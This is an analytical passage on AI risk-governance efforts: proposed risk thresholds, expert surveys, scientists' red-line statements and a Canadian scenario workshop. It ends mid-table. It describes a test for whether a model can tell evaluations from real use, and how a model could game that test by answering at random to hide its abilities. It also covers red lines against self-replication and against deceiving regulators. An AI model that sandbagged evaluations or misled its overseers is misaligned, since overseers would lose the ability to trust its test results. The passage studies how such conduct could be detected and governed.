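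Raman and colleagues recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to toxic content. They wanted "good, not perfect" limits now, with a margin of safety so that companies would have to act when a risk became substantial, before it became severe. They argued that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them. This is stricter than the Seoul text, under which a severe risk is intolerable only if the company fails to mitigate it adequately. They also warned against comparing a new model only with those already on the market, because if each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow without any company crossing a threshold.

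The thresholds vary widely in precision. The economic disruption threshold refers to "a substantial number of jobs", which gives a company little to measure. A model crosses the discrimination threshold partly by exceeding "acceptable industry standards" for bias. The industry would therefore help set its own limit, even though the paper argues that companies can't be left to decide risk tolerances alone.

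The recommendations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the most numerical, but the result can depend on the measure. In an invented example, novices planning an attack succeed 10% of the time using only the internet and 30% with the model, while human experts succeed 40% of the time. One proposed limit is an increase of 25 percentage points in the chance of success, and this model adds only 20. Another limit applies when a developer compares results with expert performance. A model crosses it if it takes novices at least halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points. Halfway between 10% and 40% is 25%, and novices with the model reach 30%, so the model is intolerable by this measure. A developer allowed to choose its scoring method can therefore influence the result.

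### From a test score to a halt in training

The paper's deception threshold is the clearest example of a measurement that leads to a specific action. Raman and colleagues consider a model intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. They thought methods for detecting deception directly were too immature to rely on, so they proposed testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, which it would need to do to behave well only when tested.

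The developer shows the model prompts from both settings and asks which is which. If half come from each, a model that guesses will be right about 50% of the time. The proposed threshold is 60%, unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. Suppose a model in training identifies 560 of 1,000 prompts correctly. Its score is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 59%, so it is below the threshold. After further training it gets 640 right, and the interval is about 61% to 67%, above the threshold. The developer should stop scaling up the model and handle it with "serious caution", because its results on other safety tests may no longer be trustworthy.

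With only 100 prompts, a score of 56% has an interval of roughly 46% to 66%, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold. Raman and colleagues suggest running a larger test when the interval includes a threshold. They also want frequent tests during training, starting before the model is capable enough to manipulate them.

But a model that had already learned to hide its abilities could answer at random and score 50% indefinitely. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 60% figure preliminary. The exception for aligned models is also hard to apply, because much of the evidence for alignment would come from the same tests that the model may be gaming. Raman and colleagues advise regulators to rely mainly on the general wording about substantial and persistent deception. That wording is harder for a model to game, but it lets a company more easily claim that its model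 hasn't crossed the threshold.

### The OECD's survey and consultation

The OECD had begun its own consultation in July 2024, citing the Seoul commitments as one reason. It put six open questions on its website and received comments from 45 people by 1 October. The project also included a more structured survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, in which Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They invited 268 members of the OECD's expert network and 111 other AI researchers, of whom 166 (44%) took part. All questions were optional, and 116 people reached the end.

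Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They strongly supported thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56) and strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They had clear views on who should set them:

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
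| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The Seoul arrangement, in which companies set their own thresholds with some outside input, is closest to the first row. Respondents also wanted more from academics (1.43) than from AI companies (1.12) or the public (0.66). About a quarter of those who gave their sector were academics, the largest group, so this ranking partly reflects who answered.

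The experts agreed less about what thresholds should require. If a model exceeds a risk threshold, they wanted the company to examine it further before release (1.49), but they were neutral on a strict rule against deployment (0.00), mainly because estimates of risk are unreliable. They gave more support to a pause when a company can't adequately mitigate a dangerous capability (0.83), and more still when a model crosses a red line, a limit that applies regardless of safeguards (1.27). The Seoul commitments forbid deployment above any kind of threshold if mitigation fails, so the companies had in principle accepted a stricter rule for risk thresholds than these experts supported.

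People from companies were more sceptical of outside scrutiny. On average, they slightly opposed using computing power to identify models that need a closer look (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). They also gave less support to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33).

Respondents to the open consultation were also divided over compute thresholds, but 26 of the 45 thought these should complement other types of threshold rather than stand alone. The source respondents recommended most often was *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, one of two policy papers by project partners, so the consultation was less independent of the survey than it looks.

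Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation. They never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and 98 statements about how to design them may have implied that thresholds were. Some respondents raised the question anyway, as did members of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures when they discussed preliminary results on 14 November 2024, two days after the Berkeley roundtable. According to the OECD (2025), participants thought that a threshold suits a danger that rises sharply at some point, as with speed limits, but may not suit others. Russell co-chaired the OECD group and took part in the Berkeley consultation, so agreement between the two exercises is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

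### What reached Paris and later rules

The best-documented influence in this case is that of governments on experts, since both projects cite Seoul as a reason for their work. There is less evidence that their findings then reached governments.

At the Paris summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held a panel with Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, among others. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post that shares its title with the 2024 paper, cites the OECD's own survey as background. The post ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and describes the discussions as having "started this urgent process". Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals to consider by the Paris summit. The UK, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, did not sign the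 Paris summit's final statement, so it could not have accepted any shared thresholds through it. The full survey report appeared on 29 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit.

The companies' safety frameworks resemble the Berkeley recommendations largely because some of the frameworks came first. Many frameworks set capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and the Berkeley recommendations cover all three. Raman and colleagues took these categories partly from frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published. Their 25-point limit also roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic was using for biological and other weapons, so another company that adopted the number could have taken it directly from Anthropic. Adoption of the 60% test for deception would be stronger evidence of Berkeley's influence, because that test is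 much more distinctive.

Under the second draft of the EU's code of practice, developers were to describe when they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not reduce its risks enough. The Seoul commitments contain almost the same condition. The drafters very probably knew the commitments, though both texts may also draw on the companies' frameworks. Berkeley's workshop is very unlikely to have influenced the draft, which came out three days later. The November paper was available earlier, but the only acknowledged influence is that of the EU draft on the final Berkeley paper. The EU planned to finish the code in May 2025, which left time for the Berkeley paper to influence the final version. A change between the second draft and the final code that matched an unusual Berkeley proposal, such as ignoring safeguards when judging some risks, would be stronger evidence of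 that influence than the general resemblance.

American state laws are even harder to connect to either project. The OECD cited a draft California bill with aims similar to those of existing compute thresholds when it opened its consultation, so the bill predates the experts' survey answers. Later legislators could copy a duty to publish thresholds from the Seoul text, a company framework or the EU code, so a law containing that duty would not be evidence of Berkeley's or the OECD's influence unless its drafting history mentioned them. At the federal level, Berkeley lost part of its intended audience just before publication, when the US government rescinded an executive order on AI safety that the paper had drawn on. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025.

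The panels that survey respondents preferred had not become normal practice by April 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the survey for the idea but still lists such panels among proposals. It describes capability thresholds as the most common way for developers to decide what risk to accept.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Participants in the Paris panel accepted that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", because setting one means deciding how safe is safe enough. This is awkward for a process built on expert advice. A biologist may know better than anyone how much a model would help a terrorist, but has no special right to decide how many deaths society should risk in return for faster medical research. Expressing the threshold as a precise number can make the problem worse, because people may mistake a moral choice for a measurement.

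At their November meeting, some members of the OECD's expert group separated the level of risk, which experts can estimate from evidence, from the tolerance for risk, which is a normative choice. Raman and colleagues propose a similar division, in which regulators set the acceptable level of harm and developers must show that their models stay within it. Aviation works roughly this way, with the regulator setting the one-in-a-billion limit and engineers calculating whether an aircraft meets it.

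The division is sound in principle but difficult to apply to capability thresholds, because they don't set a level of risk. The proposed limit, for example, would allow a model to raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 25 percentage points. If ten people a year attempted such an attack with the model's help, a model at the limit would add 2.5 successful attacks a year. If one person tried every hundred years, it would add one every 400 years. A government might accept only the second risk, but the same threshold permits both. Whoever chose the 25 points made an assumption about the number of attackers and a decision about how much harm is tolerable, and a minister who approves the figure may not notice either.

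Value judgements also enter the estimates. Raman and colleagues observe that tolerance for risk may depend on whether experts count lives lost or effects on quality of life. Experts must also decide how cautious to be when they choose whether to compare the threshold with their average estimate or with the top of the plausible range. They could leave these choices to officials by reporting results under several assumptions, but officials would then need enough technical knowledge to understand them.

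Some survey respondents doubted that the public knew enough to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate the risk of a cyberattack, but it doesn't justify excluding people from deciding how much of that risk to accept.

Leaving risk tolerance to governments also leaves open which government decides. The Seoul commitments mention only a company's home government, defined as that of the country where it is headquartered. Kenya, for example, joined the ministerial statement but is home to none of the 16 companies that originally signed the commitments. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one, so a threshold that suits the American government could expose Kenyans to a risk their own government would have refused.

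## Scientists' dialogues and the campaign for red lines

A track-two dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from different countries, often on a subject that their governments find hard to discuss. Participants speak for themselves, so they can try out a compromise without committing their governments or anyone else to it. A government roundtable usually ends with a summary that doesn't name the speakers, but the best-known dialogues on AI have ended with a short statement that participants sign by name. Readers can see who accepted the whole text, but not who disliked parts of it or which proposals the group dropped.

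The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western scientists together five times between October 2023 and April 2026. In early statements, the participants called for "red lines", meaning AI uses or behaviours that governments would prohibit. In September 2025 some of them backed a larger campaign that asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

These meetings had some ties to governments. IDAIS signatories have included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; two staff members of a research institute under China's industry ministry; and an official of Singapore's media regulator. Such people can take ideas to the relevant offices in their governments, but it is harder to tell whether they are giving a personal opinion or one their government has already cleared.

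### Five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

The organisers' record of the first four meetings, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories and summarises each statement. The fifth meeting took place in London:

| Meeting | Date | Signatories included | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang | Registration and audits of powerful models; red lines that trigger a shutdown |
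| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Five specific red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Mary Robinson, Tino Cuéllar, Yi Zeng | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Dan Hendrycks | Safety checks, verifiable global red lines, AI that is safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons |

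Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the Ditchley meeting. Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, was a partner in the event and released the statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. If an AI system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). But the statement didn't specify the red lines.

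The Beijing meeting filled that gap. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
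- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other four lines

In Venice the scientists discussed how to enforce these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and governments could require expert approval before any further training or deployment. An international body would coordinate the national authorities, and countries that ignored the common standards might lose access to markets.

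The Shanghai statement focused on deception and warned that some existing systems had already shown a tendency to undermine their creators' controls. By the London meeting, the scientists were more worried about what people could do with AI in the near future. They predicted that within a year, non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. The London statement doesn't use the term "red lines", but it asks governments and developers to set thresholds for testing and delayed release, and to put them in a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises.

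The change of subject also points to a weakness in the Beijing list. Two years after the scientists proposed a line against autonomous cyberattacks, the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. They didn't claim that a system had crossed the line, and nobody had the authority to decide whether one had or to shut it down.

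### How both sides could sign the same text

Participants at the London meeting drafted and signed the statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organisers don't explain in their accounts who wrote the first draft or how the group settled disagreements, but the finished texts contain some clues.

The drafters left out much of what divides the United States and China. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements never mention American export controls on AI chips or either country's use of AI on the battlefield. The London statement blames "non-state actors" for the threat, so neither government had to accept that it was part of the problem. The Venice statement asks states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

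The red lines also used words that each side could interpret for itself. Hardly anyone would defend an AI system that increased its power "unduly", but an American regulator and a Chinese one might disagree about when an increase becomes undue. The same is true of "substantially" and "serious" in the other red lines.

Each statement also exists in both English and Chinese, and the versions don't always match. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints both versions of the London text. The English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English definition of non-state actors covers non-governmental groups and individuals, but the Chinese one covers anyone acting without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a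 government's behalf therefore fits only the English definition. These are probably translation errors, since nobody gains from the mismatched numbers. But the two governments have long accused each other of sponsoring hackers, so official negotiators would have to settle the definition, while scientists can sign a statement without doing so.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations supported it. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

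The campaign drew directly on IDAIS. Its website cites the Beijing statement as the source for a possible ban on AI that can replicate itself, which it describes as a consensus among high-level Chinese and American scientists. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed both the statement and the campaign's text, and the director of CHAI helped organise the campaign. This is clear evidence that one expert text influenced another, but not that either influenced a government.

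The Global Call doesn't commit its supporters to any particular red line. Its organisers give examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on social scoring and on systems that nobody can switch off, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them assemble an unusually broad coalition, because a campaigner against biased algorithms and a researcher worried about human extinction can both support "red lines" even if they disagree about where to draw every one of them. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter against the Bletchley summit's narrow focus.

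Under the organisers' plan for enforcement, a treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body would check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. As steps towards this, they suggested that states could endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments, could then define more at its July meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could begin negotiating without one.

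### How the Athens Roundtable reached its recommendations

The seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law met in London on 4 December 2025, with about 140 participants. The Future Society organised it with the OECD and UNESCO. Speakers included the UN's technology envoy, an adviser at the EU's AI Office and an Anthropic policy executive, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

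Earlier events had largely set the agenda. The Future Society had helped launch the Global Call in September and had co-run an OECD workshop on AI incidents in November. After public panels in the morning, the roundtable held one closed session on red lines and another on incidents. Participants in the red-lines session had to list AI risks that nobody should ever permit. They could argue about which risks to include, but the task presupposed that such a list should exist.

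This session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries under the Chatham House Rule. In small groups, they named unacceptable risks and considered whether a ban on each would be politically feasible, measurable and clear. The Future Society's staff then transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussions using the software platform deliberAIde, and sorted the results under seven headings. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* says the ideas it includes "gathered notable support" but not full consensus, and gives no count of that support.

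In the discussion of loss of control, participants feared that AI might improve itself faster than people could follow, and they considered an outright ban on models that update themselves in real time. But some pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. Others expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and thought a universal rule would need cooperation between the US and China. The resulting recommendations were more modest: hold companies to the safety policies they had already published, make developers disclose more, and tighten restrictions automatically when models reached certain capabilities.

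Some of the text came from the staff, not the meeting. The report's section on red lines "discussed by participants" mentions a European Commission investigation into AI-generated sexual images of children that began in January 2026, several weeks after the event. This is harmless background, but readers can't tell what else the staff added.

The participants mostly agreed that governments should take gradual steps, such as model laws, conditions in government contracts and better enforcement of existing rules, rather than wait for an ambitious treaty. This conclusion was awkward for the campaign that had inspired their session. Several wanted courts to apply existing chemical and biological weapons treaties to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. Many warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" if nobody could verify compliance.

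### Did the dialogues inform official negotiations?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that statements from scientists' dialogues, such as those in Ditchley and Beijing, "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". ITU doesn't name the negotiations in the report.

The sources in its notes do little to support this claim. Two are the Ditchley and Beijing statements, which show what the scientists wanted but not how officials responded. The note attached to the claim cites a 2025 paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues. Its title suggests it covers what the two countries could discuss, not what earlier talks achieved. The paper's first author appears to be Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted most of the dialogues.

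The next sentence in ITU's report, about best practices, cites a guide to running such meetings. ITU dates the guide to April 2025, but Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) had published one with the same title, *International AI safety dialogues*, on 31 October 2023. They called such meetings "a promising way" to reduce large-scale risks, but they were judging the meetings' potential and could not have known about any effect on later negotiations. Fynn Heide, one of the three, was the press contact for the Ditchley statement and now runs the Safe AI Forum.

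The Ditchley meeting came too late to have much influence on the Bletchley summit. ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, when the summit's programme was already public and a draft communique was circulating. Individual scientists may still have taken arguments from Ditchley to Bletchley, since Yi Zeng signed the Ditchley statement and then chaired a roundtable at the summit.

The Beijing dialogue is more likely to have influenced the Seoul summit of May 2024, held two months later. The thresholds that ministers suggested in Seoul, on weapons and on evading human oversight, resemble Beijing's red lines, but American companies had already published similar limits. The dialogue has a closer link to one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Its head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March, and the company joined the Seoul commitments in May. He may simply have supported both for the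 same reasons.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about it. The scientists met officials again in Shanghai. The dialogues therefore did inform part of one government, in the ordinary sense of "inform". But the organisers don't name the officials or report anything they did afterwards, and the officials may have expressed enthusiasm only because they were polite hosts. The organisers' accounts mention no comparable meeting with serving American officials, although a group of unnamed policymakers joined the scientists in Venice.

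### American and Chinese statements since 2024

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line the two governments have accepted, but it is not on the Beijing list, which covers AI that helps people design weapons but not who may launch them. The scientists described their list as incomplete, and they may have made it easier for the two sides to discuss AI. But if officials had taken their red lines from the dialogues, they would probably have started with one of the five on the list.

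China's public statements are also weak evidence for ITU's claim. Four months after the Beijing dialogue, the government promised in the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) to ensure AI's "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Almost any government could have written that without expert advice. Chinese officials had also raised the subject before the dialogues began. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites remarks by China's ambassador at a UN Security Council briefing on AI three months before the Ditchley meeting.

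Premier Li Qiang told a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025 that the world urgently needed a consensus on balancing AI's development and security, according to AFP's *China says balance between AI development, security 'urgently requires consensus'* (2025). The IDAIS meeting in the same city had ended only the day before, which left little time for it to influence the speech. Chinese leaders also had closer advisers, such as the scientist Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April and whose name isn't on any of the first four IDAIS statements. Zheng warned at the conference that AI might improve itself beyond human control, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the same week as Li's speech, US President Donald Trump announced a strategy to reduce regulation of AI.

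The two governments had moved closer by 2026. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in Beijing that spring. In September the US announced that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

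The September agreement is the closest match so far to what the scientists had asked for. The London statement, five months earlier, had given the US and China a particular responsibility to coordinate and had called for arrangements for countries to share information about AI-enabled threats. But rival powers have used emergency channels since the Cold War, so officials didn't need scientists to suggest one. Other unofficial visitors were also making a similar case. A group from an American think tank went to Shanghai and Beijing in late April to discuss loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* notes that the US administration was already monitoring such risks. The September agreement would therefore have been almost as likely without IDAIS.

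### Whether governments have agreed any red lines

By late 2026 there was no public record of the broad international agreement that the Global Call had demanded. Governments had accepted only a few narrower limits. The US–China understanding on nuclear weapons covers two countries and one use of AI, and neither side can easily check whether the other is complying. In 2021 all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it isn't binding. EU law bans certain uses of AI within the EU.

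The steps planned for 2026 appear to have produced discussion but no prohibitions. The Global Call's organisers published a progress report that mentions a workshop they held during the New Delhi summit, but not an endorsement of red lines by the summit itself, which they would almost certainly have mentioned. They had also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on red lines. However, the United Nations University describes the panel's task as providing a foundation for governance "without prescribing policy directly", so the panel could explain which limits are measurable but probably could not tell governments to adopt them. There is no public record of an agreed list from the UN dialogue either. The US and China had agreed to talk, but not to prohibit anything. The appeals led in late 2026 by France, and by Norway with Finland, asked for evaluations and control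 of frontier models but set no binding limits.

### Do repeated signatures show wider agreement?

A sceptic could reply that so many statements make a small group look like a movement. The first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from only 58 people. Six people signed all four, including Heide and Adam Gleave, who run organisations behind the dialogues. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed an earlier statement. Eight of the 14 steering committee members listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had also signed an IDAIS statement. An official who received all these documents might think that several groups had reached the same conclusion separately.

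The invitations probably also make the signatories less representative of scientists in their countries. Scientists who think the extreme risks are fanciful have little reason to spend three days drafting a warning about them, and would not sign it if they attended. The signatures therefore don't show how common the signatories' view is in either country.

The campaign's organisers answer that support is much wider than this core. They point to Nobel laureates, former heads of government and company researchers among their signatories. They also held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch, and report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every one. The range of signatories is a good reply to the charge that only AI safety researchers care about red lines, though it is less impressive when the text does not specify the red lines. The workshops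 are weaker evidence because the campaign had published examples in advance, and The Future Society had built the Athens session on the campaign. Participants there also had separate headings for critical infrastructure and human rights, neither of which is among the six areas.

The organisers also argue that rivals have agreed to prohibitions before. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union both joined the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological weapons. These precedents show that hostility doesn't rule out a treaty, but they also support the Athens participants' concern about verification. The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme after joining it. Better technical checks would help, but in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua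 University, Dong thinks it would be naive to expect verification to take the politics out of AI. Governments would still have to decide where to draw the red lines.

The sceptics also overlook the value of agreement between people from rival countries. A Chinese company head or former diplomat is unlikely to sign a public warning about existential risk if Beijing strongly objects, so their signatures suggest that the government at least tolerates the idea. That helps an American official decide whether talks are worthwhile, even if the same people sign every year. But a government can tolerate the idea without being close to committing to it. The organisers of the Global Call list representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark at their workshops, but none from the American or Chinese government.

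## A scenario workshop for Canada's security officials

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Privy Council Office (PCO), which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, both then at CIGI, wrote the summary report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. It separates the organisers' ideas from the participants' discussion, so readers can tell where each conclusion came from.

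### Thirty combinations and five scenarios

Participants received a background paper before the workshop. It describes three uncertainties about AI:

- how quickly its capabilities grow, from a stall to an exponential rise that ends in artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that far exceeds people at most or all mental tasks
- whether people can reliably control it
- whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier

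With five rates of growth, two levels of control and three numbers of developers, there are 30 combinations. At GO-Science's workshops in Britain, experts had voted to help choose the scenarios, but in Ottawa the organisers chose five in advance. All of them take place in 2030:

| Scenario | AI's capabilities | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's | Users in many countries |
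| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly its users |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more rival companies or states |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody |

Participants discussed the scenarios in breakout groups under the Chatham House Rule, then all met to compare conclusions. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight agency, ran two of the groups. The organisers split Hypercompetition into a version with companies and one with states, and Hyperpower into an American and a Chinese version, so the record covers seven discussions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't give group sizes. If seven groups met separately, they had about four people each, so "several participants" in the record may mean three.

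### One scenario, from assumptions to responses

In "Precarious Precipice", AI agents can complete computer work that would take an expert hours or days, and factories and other workplaces use millions of humanoid robots. Developers haven't reached AGI because a few mental abilities have proved hard to automate. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing, and one breakthrough could lead quickly to superintelligence.

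The background paper draws a dilemma from these assumptions. A country that adopts AI too slowly will lose economic and military strength to its rivals, but one that adopts it too quickly will depend on systems that sometimes fail, and people may gradually lose their say in economic and political decisions. No country can choose a safe pace alone, because others would overtake it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore suggest common reliability standards, a way to pause work on AGI and, if necessary, international limits on adoption.

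The participants paid more attention to domestic effects. They expected AI to produce or filter most of the information people see, which would weaken trust in public debate. Large job losses could damage social cohesion while AI made it easier for individuals to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons. One participant feared that after "deep automatization" nobody would remember how to do the work by hand, which could leave a country unable to run its infrastructure if the AI failed.

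Their proposals included licences for developing and deploying AI, laws that set broad principles and can adapt to new technology, and an incident-reporting system like aviation's. They also wanted better housing and income support, and archives to preserve human knowledge. Several of these would be useful even if AGI never arrived. But the record contains no ranking or cost estimates, and a reporting system is far cheaper than a larger welfare state.

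### Did the choice of scenarios steer the group?

Only six of the 30 combinations involve superintelligence, but three of the five scenarios and five of the seven discussions did. The organisers didn't need to match the six-in-30 proportion, because the combinations aren't equally likely. Still, people who spend most of a day discussing superintelligence will probably recommend that governments prepare for it.

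Some conclusions also follow directly from the scenarios' assumptions. The "Rogue ASI" scenario assumes that once an AI system can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it". The participants who discussed this scenario decided that the most important strategy was to prevent such a system through international agreements. Anyone who accepts the assumption has little choice but to agree, so their conclusion doesn't show that the assumption is right.

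The two "Hyperpower" discussions differed greatly depending on whether the country was the US or China. In the American version, participants debated whether superintelligence might solve most of the world's problems, but also feared that a rival would launch a nuclear strike before the US became too powerful. In the Chinese version, they identified no benefits, and some thought this scenario "would mean the end of the world". The AI was equally capable in both, so the difference reflects what participants already thought of the two governments.

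Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has objected more broadly to debates of this kind, though he wasn't discussing the workshop. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he calls for an approach based on AI as it exists today and what people can foresee in the near future. He also considers numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction misleading because they are only a "gut vibe check". His company sells AI, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a calmer debate, but a government with few AI specialists does have to decide which scenarios they should spend time on.

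Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and governments usually neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, which they consider highly unlikely by 2030, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They see a scenario exercise as a way to temporarily set aside which scenarios are most likely and ask "What if they occurred?" They add that governments would be irresponsible to have no plan even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only 5%.

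This is a good defence of discussing extreme scenarios. A security service that planned only for likely events would do its job poorly. The workshop also included a mild scenario, "AI Stall", which raised some serious concerns. One participant thought that wider use of existing AI would "entirely change the national security landscape" even without much technical progress. Experts also worry about extreme risks without organisers assigning them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security experts, found urgent concern about catastrophic risks from AI, although the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, supported the project.

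But the defence doesn't show how much governments should do. A 5% chance of disaster justifies making a plan, but how much to spend also depends on the plan's cost and whether it would work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" but don't estimate them, even though their suggestions include stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and preparations for a long internet shutdown.

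Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" actions from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no regrets actions and keep the bets ready, but they think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible. Some of the bets conflict. The one for "AI Stall" is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory barriers, while those for "Precarious Precipice" include international limits on adoption. As with GO-Science's scenarios, a government would still need its own estimate of how likely each scenario was.

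### What the executive summary took from the discussion

The published report has an executive summary, a long middle part adapted from the background paper, and an appendix about the discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the summary draws on both the workshop and background literature. The summary begins with what they call the "overarching finding of this workshop", that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, including the possibility of AGI or ASI in the next five years.

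Only part of this finding is in the appendix:

| Claim or proposal | Executive summary | Middle part | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
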